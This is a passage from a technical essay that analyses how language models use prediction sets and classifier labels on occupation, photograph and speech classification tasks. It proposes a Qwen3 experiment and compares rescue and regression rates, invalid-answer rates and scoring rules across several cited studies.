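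The remark by Liu and colleagues could therefore be correct about adoption but misleading about reliance. It is better supported that more capable models benefit more from lists that contain the right answer. There is no good evidence yet that they are more willing to follow a prediction set that contradicts their own answer.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would use one model family, so that models of different sizes have had similar training. Qwen3 would suit, because it comes in many sizes and its users can switch written reasoning on and off. The biographies would do for the task:

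1. Build one prediction set for each of the 2,000 biographies and give the same sets to every model.
2. Have each model answer every biography 20 times without a set. Use ten of the runs to find the cases where its usual answer lies outside the set, and the other ten as the baseline.
3. Make a corrupted copy of each set that contains the right label, replacing that label with a plausible wrong one so that the length stays the same.
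4. Show each model the valid and corrupted versions in separate prompts, five times each, with a stated coverage of 90%, a stated coverage of 60% and no stated coverage.

Splitting the runs in the second step guards against chance results. If the model answered "dentist" only by chance in the runs used to select a case, it would often answer something else the next time, and the prediction set would seem to have caused the change. Kawada and Kellis avoid a similar problem by taking 48 unaided answers to each question and using half for selection and the other half for analysis.

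The corrupted sets are needed because natural failures are too rare. With 90% coverage, only about 200 of the 2,000 sets omit the right label, and a model might answer 80 of those cases correctly without the set. An estimate from 80 cases has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Corrupting the sets could raise the number of usable cases to around 1,500 and cut the margin to about 2.5 points. Natural failures should still be counted separately, since they tend to occur with confusing biographies, while the corrupted sets also omit the right label when it is obvious.

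Each prompt contains only one case, so a model can't observe the actual coverage. Researchers can therefore run the valid and corrupted versions of every set and weight the results afterwards to represent 90% or 60% coverage. Only the coverage stated in the prompt has to vary between runs. When the prompt states 90% but the actual coverage is 60%, a model that is good at judging the biographies should still choose answers outside the corrupted sets.

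If reliance grows with capability, larger models will move into the set more often than smaller ones in both the valid and corrupted versions, when both are equally sure of their unaided answers. Matching on confidence is important because larger models will be surer on average. If only adoption grows, more of the larger models' answers will end up in the valid sets, but they won't move there more often when they start outside. If larger models are better judges, they will move into valid sets more and corrupted sets less, and they will follow both less readily when the prompt states 60%.

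This comes to 50 answers per biography, or 100,000 per model. Liu and colleagues got 96,000 answers from Llama-3.2-3B in under two hours on a single consumer graphics card. Larger models would take longer, and written reasoning would add much more time. Still, it would be worth running at least some of the larger models three ways: with no reasoning, with reasoning after the set appears, and with reasoning finished before it appears.

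## When the set is wrong or the answer is not a valid label

A model that always answered from the prediction set would be wrong whenever the set omitted the correct answer, but a model that answered from outside the set when it contained the correct answer would also be wrong. Liu and colleagues report their models' accuracy separately for answers inside and outside the set.

| Task | Right when inside the set (%) | Right when outside it (%) | Invalid when outside it (%) |
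|---|---|---|---|
| FACET (photographs) | 78.4 | 38.0 | 25.1 |
| BiosBias (biographies) | 80.6 | 76.7 | 9.3 |
| RAVDESS (speech) | 46.6 | 0.0 | 41.8 |

Leaving the set looks like a bad idea here, especially for photographs and speech. But Liu and colleagues count an invalid answer as an answer outside the set, so the middle column mixes poor judgement with failure to produce a label at all. Removing the invalid answers gives the accuracy of true departures:

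share of departures that are right = right outside / (1 − invalid outside)

This is about 51% for photographs and about 85% for biographies, where it is higher than the accuracy inside the set. It is still zero for speech.

Liu and colleagues also observe that invalid answers often occur when the model doesn't pick from the set. This must always be the case, because the set contains only valid labels.

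### Models mostly left the set at the right times

A departure from the set can be right only when the set misses the correct answer. So if 85% of departures on the biographies were right, at least 85% of them were in missed cases, although only about one case in ten is missed. For the photographs, at least 51% of departures were in missed cases, which again make up about one case in ten. In both tasks, the models must have had some evidence about which sets were wrong.

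On speech emotion recognition, GPT-4o-audio-preview was wrong every time the set omitted the correct label. It recognized emotion poorly even without a set, so it had little basis for answering outside one.

These rates probably combine all five kinds of set that Liu and colleagues tested. On the biographies, the average accuracy over all five kinds was 80.4%, which is between 76.7% and 80.6%. Accuracy with the basic sets alone was 80.7%, slightly above both rates, and an average can't be higher than both of its parts. The speech figures also fit the pooled data better than the basic sets alone.

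### How many missed cases the models rescued

Applying these rates to the basic sets gives a rough estimate of what happened in each task, as a share of all answers.

| Task | Outside the set (%) | Right (%) | Valid but wrong (%) | Invalid (%) | Cases the set missed (%) | Missed cases rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 10.1 | about 1 in 9 |
| BiosBias | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10.5 | about 1 in 4 |
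| RAVDESS | 7.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 11.7 | none |

The biography sets omitted the correct label in 10.5% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini answered outside the set in 3.2%. Even if all of those answers had been right, it would have answered at most 31% of the missed cases correctly. This limit doesn't depend on the pooled rates.

GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy on biographies was 80.7%, but it was right in an estimated 87% of cases where the set contained the correct label and 24% of cases where it didn't. It is unknown how often the model would have got the latter cases right without a set, because its mistakes probably overlap with the classifier's.

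GPT-4o-mini rarely answered outside the set, but forcing it to stay inside would have lowered its accuracy. It would have lost the 2.5% of answers that were outside the set and right, and gained at most the 0.8% that were outside and wrong or invalid. Its accuracy would have fallen to 79.0% at best, the same as with no set. The same restriction could have helped or hurt slightly for photographs, and could only have helped for speech.

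### Why more departures might not help

GPT-4o-mini was right 85% of the time when it answered outside the biography sets, but this doesn't show that it should have done so more often. It presumably left the sets when its evidence for another answer was strongest, so it might have been right less often had it also left them in the cases where it stayed inside.

When the model answered from inside the basic set, the set lacked the correct label only about 8% of the time. If a prompt pushed the model to leave the set in a random selection of these cases, the new answers would be right at most 8% of the time, and they would replace answers that were right about 81% of the time. Leaving the set more often would help only if the model could identify the remaining cases where the correct label was missing and knew what that label was.

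Preventing the model from answering outside the set can even help, as it did in most of Vishwakarma and colleagues' tests, where the second prompt showed only the options in the set. They warn, though, that running the procedure several times would require higher coverage in each round, because a correct option can't return once it has been removed. With two rounds at 95% coverage, up to 10% of questions could lose their correct answer.

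### Where invalid answers come from

A model can give an invalid answer by paraphrasing a label, inventing a more precise one, giving two labels at once, refusing, or adding extra text around a valid label. Liu and colleagues report a single rate for all of these.

Their label lists may explain some of the invalid answers. The biography labels are everyday nouns such as "dentist", which are easy to repeat exactly. The photograph labels include "Boatman", "Repairman" and "Computer User", where a model might more naturally write "sailor", "mechanic" or "programmer". The speech emotion labels are mostly adjectives, but one is the noun "Disgust", which a model could easily write as "disgusted". An audio model might also decline to judge how a stranger feels. The share of invalid answers rises from biographies to photographs to speech, though each task also used a different model.

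Researchers who use language models to label text have the same problem. In *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds. Exploring Model Label Variation*, Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy (2023) had four open models label reviews and tweets. Under 1% of replies were invalid when there were two or three possible labels, but 13% were invalid when there were five topics to choose from, such as "fashion accessories" or "domestic appliances". The researchers attribute the difference to the larger number of labels and their more descriptive names. Five is still a short list, so the names may matter more than the number.

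In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) gave small open models the full instructions that political scientists write for human coders. They then read a sample of replies from one model, Mistral-7B, and counted how many broke the rules about labels:

| Texts | Possible labels | Replies read | Broke the rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 24 | 0 |
| Protests in the United States | 8 | 50 | 2 |
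| Party manifestos | 142 | 62 | 45 |

Some of the manifesto replies contained labels that didn't exist. Others gave two labels, such as "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)" for a sentence about school funding. The model had earlier done well on a test of whether it used permitted labels, but that test used the Pakistan texts, which had only 12 labels. A model that passes such a test may still fail when the list is longer.

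Adding a classifier's output to the prompt can make a language model less likely to answer in the required format. *Supervised Knowledge Makes Large Language Models Better In-context Learners* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on questions about short passages, some of which didn't contain the answer. ChatGPT had to reply in JSON, and did so 97% of the time without a smaller model's prediction in the prompt and 85% of the time with one.

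Prediction sets could have the opposite effect, because a set repeats some valid labels just before the model answers, which may make it more likely to copy one exactly. Part of the improvement that Liu and colleagues found, especially in speech, could then come from better formatting rather than better judgement. Reporting the rate of invalid answers with and without the set would show how much.

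### How scoring changes the result

The same reply can count as adoption, a departure or an invalid answer, depending on the scoring rule. The table shows four hypothetical replies about a dentist when the prediction set was "surgeon, physician".

| Reply | Must match a label exactly | First label in the text counts |
|---|---|---|
| "Dentist" | departure | departure |
| "Dentist, because she treats teeth" | invalid | departure |
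| "Not a surgeon or physician. Dentist" | invalid | inside the set |
| "Orthodontist" | invalid | invalid |

Exact matching marks a reply as a failure if the model correctly answers outside the prediction set but adds a short explanation. Taking the first label in the reply avoids this. Halterman and Keith use this rule, which works well for replies that start with the label and then explain it, as Mistral-7B's often did. It would be risky for prediction sets, because a model that rejects a set may well mention its labels first, and the rule would then record the rejection as adoption.

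Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues instead replace each invalid reply with the most common label for the task. This keeps the number of answers constant, but it hides failures and sometimes gives credit for them. If "professor" were the most common occupation, the reply "orthodontist" would be changed to "professor" and would count as adoption whenever the set included "professor".

Another approach prevents invalid answers by restricting the model to the labels in the set. Vishwakarma and colleagues chose it because a freely written reply might not be a valid option. But it always produces an answer, even when the model would most likely refuse. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of starting a refusal, a 6% chance of writing "surgeon" and a 2% chance of writing "dentist". Restricted to the labels, it answers "surgeon" with an apparent confidence of about 75%, and the likely refusal goes unrecorded.

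Restricting the output to valid labels is fine for a system that needs a label every time. Researchers studying reliance should also record how much probability the valid labels had before the restriction, or let the model answer freely in a sample of cases. Halterman and Keith did not restrict the output, partly because earlier work had found that generated text was more accurate than restricted output.

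### Overruling a classifier's single label

Liu and colleagues don't publish separate counts of good and bad departures, but researchers have counted them for single labels. In Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models*, GPT-3.5 saw up to 32 worked examples. Each gave the label that a small trained classifier had chosen, the classifier's confidence and the true label. GPT-3.5 then saw a new case with the classifier's label and confidence, and gave its own answer. (This is a different group from the Xu and colleagues who removed right labels from lists.)

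Yang and colleagues built on this by testing a classifier on texts from different sources than its training data. They mostly gave ChatGPT no worked examples. The last column of the table is an estimate from the other published figures.

| Task | Language model | Labels overruled (%) | Of those, now right (%) | Classifier's mistakes corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | GPT-3.5 | 0.22 | 82 | about 2 |
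| Film reviews | GPT-3.5 | 0.23 | 100 | about 6 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | GPT-3.5 | 12.5 | 65 | about 48 |
| Mixed tasks, unfamiliar sources | ChatGPT | 3.02 | 58 | about 9 |
| Mixed tasks, unfamiliar sources | Llama 2 7B | 0.50 | 52 | about 1 |

In every row except the third, the models followed the classifier at least 97% of the time and corrected few of its mistakes. On the sentence-inference task, GPT-3.5 kept the classifier's label in 99.8% of cases, although the classifier was wrong in 11%.

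Some of these figures are unreliable. The perfect score for film reviews comes from only two of the 872 reviews. Llama 2 overruled fewer than 200 labels, so its 52% has a margin of error of about seven points and could easily be due to chance. The sentence-inference row also conflicts with the main results in the same paper, where GPT-3.5 improved on the classifier by 0.63 percentage points, which it couldn't have done by changing 0.22% of the labels. Perhaps the two figures come from runs with different worked examples.

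Stating the classifier's confidence for each case raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same-meaning task from 83.1%, the same as the classifier's, to 86.0%. With the confidence figures, GPT-3.5 mostly overruled labels with low confidence. In Yang and colleagues' results, ChatGPT's scores without confidence figures matched the classifier's to two decimal places on seven of eight tasks, so it must have copied nearly every label.

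This may help explain why models adopt prediction sets so often, because the biography prompt contains no confidence figure either. Stating 90% coverage wouldn't help a model tell which sets to doubt, since that number is the same for every case. A probability next to each label would be closer to what Xu and colleagues provided.

Copying was not a foolish policy for ChatGPT. It averaged 67% alone on those tasks, the classifier 80%, and the two together only slightly more than the classifier. The danger comes when the classifier gets worse and the model doesn't notice. Xu and colleagues tested this with sentence pairs that people had written to fool language models:

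| Who answered | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with worked examples only | 54.7 |
| Classifier alone | 30.8 |
| GPT-3.5 with the classifier's labels and confidence | 47.4 |

With three possible answers, the classifier did worse than guessing, and it lowered GPT-3.5's score by seven points. The worked examples came from the ordinary version of the task, where the classifier was right almost 90% of the time, so they showed GPT-3.5 a level of accuracy that no longer applied. Prediction sets have the same weakness when new cases differ from the calibration data.

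### When the supplied evidence is divided

Newer models also do better at overruling evidence in some situations than in others. In *Beyond the Vote*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026) asked four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models to classify rows of data, such as medical or financial records. For each new row, the prompt showed the eight most similar rows with their labels. They compared the models' answers with a vote among the eight, weighted towards the closer rows.

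The vote was slightly more accurate overall, at 85.5% against 85.3% for the best model. But when the eight labels split four to four, three of the four models beat the vote, Gemma 3 27B by 3.6 percentage points. When five, six or seven of the eight agreed, every model did worse than the vote, because each overruled more right answers than wrong ones. Even with a split vote, all four models did worse on average when the eight rows were unusually different from the new one.

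The prompt didn't show the result of the vote, so this wasn't a test of resisting a suggestion. The findings do suggest letting a model disagree when the other evidence is divided and the case isn't too unusual. For prediction sets, the length of the set isn't a safe guide to how divided the evidence is, since Vishwakarma and colleagues found lower coverage for short sets in some of their tests. The classifier's probabilities would be a better guide.

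### Answering first, with a threshold for overruling the set

A more direct remedy is to get the model's own answer before it sees the set, and to let that answer stand only if it's firm enough. For biographies it could work like this:

1. Ask the model for an occupation eight times without the set.
2. If the most common answer is in the set, keep it.
3. If it's outside the set but at least *k* of the eight replies agree on it, keep it anyway.
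4. Otherwise, show the model the set and use its new answer.

Researchers don't appear to have tested this with prediction sets. The closest test, *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), used 150 competition maths questions and three open reasoning models. A model's most common answer over 16 attempts was the default, and a different answer replaced it only if at least *k* of eight further attempts agreed on that answer. The further attempts came from the same model, from programs it had written, or from another model.

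Ma and Zhang call a change from wrong to right a rescue and a change from right to wrong a regression. Changes from one wrong answer to another don't count, so

change in accuracy = (rescues − regressions) / number of cases

The programs gave the clearest benefit. They produced 2.8 rescues and 0.7 regressions per 100 cases with *k* = 5, and 2.6 rescues and no regressions with *k* = 6. Further attempts by the same model hardly changed anything and never produced seven matching votes for a new answer.

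A stricter threshold can only reduce the number of changes, so fewer regressions don't prove that the remaining changes are more reliable. When a more accurate model supplied the further attempts, 84% of changes were rescues at *k* = 7 but 54% were at *k* = 8. The second figure comes from five questions and may be noise, but the share of rescues didn't rise steadily with the threshold.

Suppose the rule for biographies leads to 60 departures in 1,000 cases at *k* = 6, with 40 rescues and 12 regressions compared with always showing the set, so accuracy rises by 2.8 points. At *k* = 8 there might be 25 departures, with 18 rescues and 5 regressions, for a gain of 1.3 points. The stricter rule causes fewer regressions but is the worse choice because it also produces far fewer rescues. Finding the best *k* requires counting rescues and regressions on cases with known answers.

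Agreement between eight replies is also weaker evidence than it looks. A biography that misleads a model once will probably mislead it eight times, so unanimity doesn't show that an answer outside a short set is likely enough to be right to justify choosing it. In one of Ma and Zhang's tests, a model was shown the candidate answers to multiple-choice science questions and could change the default only if its further attempts were unanimous. All 13 changes corrected a wrong answer, though several may have come from the same question. They also had a larger model choose among candidate answers to maths problems, which raised accuracy by 4.9 points on one group of questions and lowered it by 1.1 on another.

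Invalid answers also interfere with agreement thresholds. Ma and Zhang count an unusable output as supporting no answer. When the default was wrong and the rule required all eight programs to agree, about two-thirds of the cases stayed wrong because too few programs produced a usable answer. Similarly, a few replies of "orthodontist" could block a correct "dentist" in an occupation task unless the researchers first decide how to treat near matches.

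A rule for combining two sources is useful only if it beats the better source alone. Ma and Zhang's weakest model gained 14 points at *k* = 5 when the strongest one could overrule it, reaching about 83.6%, but the strongest model's eight attempts scored 84.0% by themselves. GPT-4o-mini with the biography sets did beat the better source. In the speech task, the model with the set was far less accurate than the classifier's top label, and no threshold for departures could close that gap because none of the departures were right.
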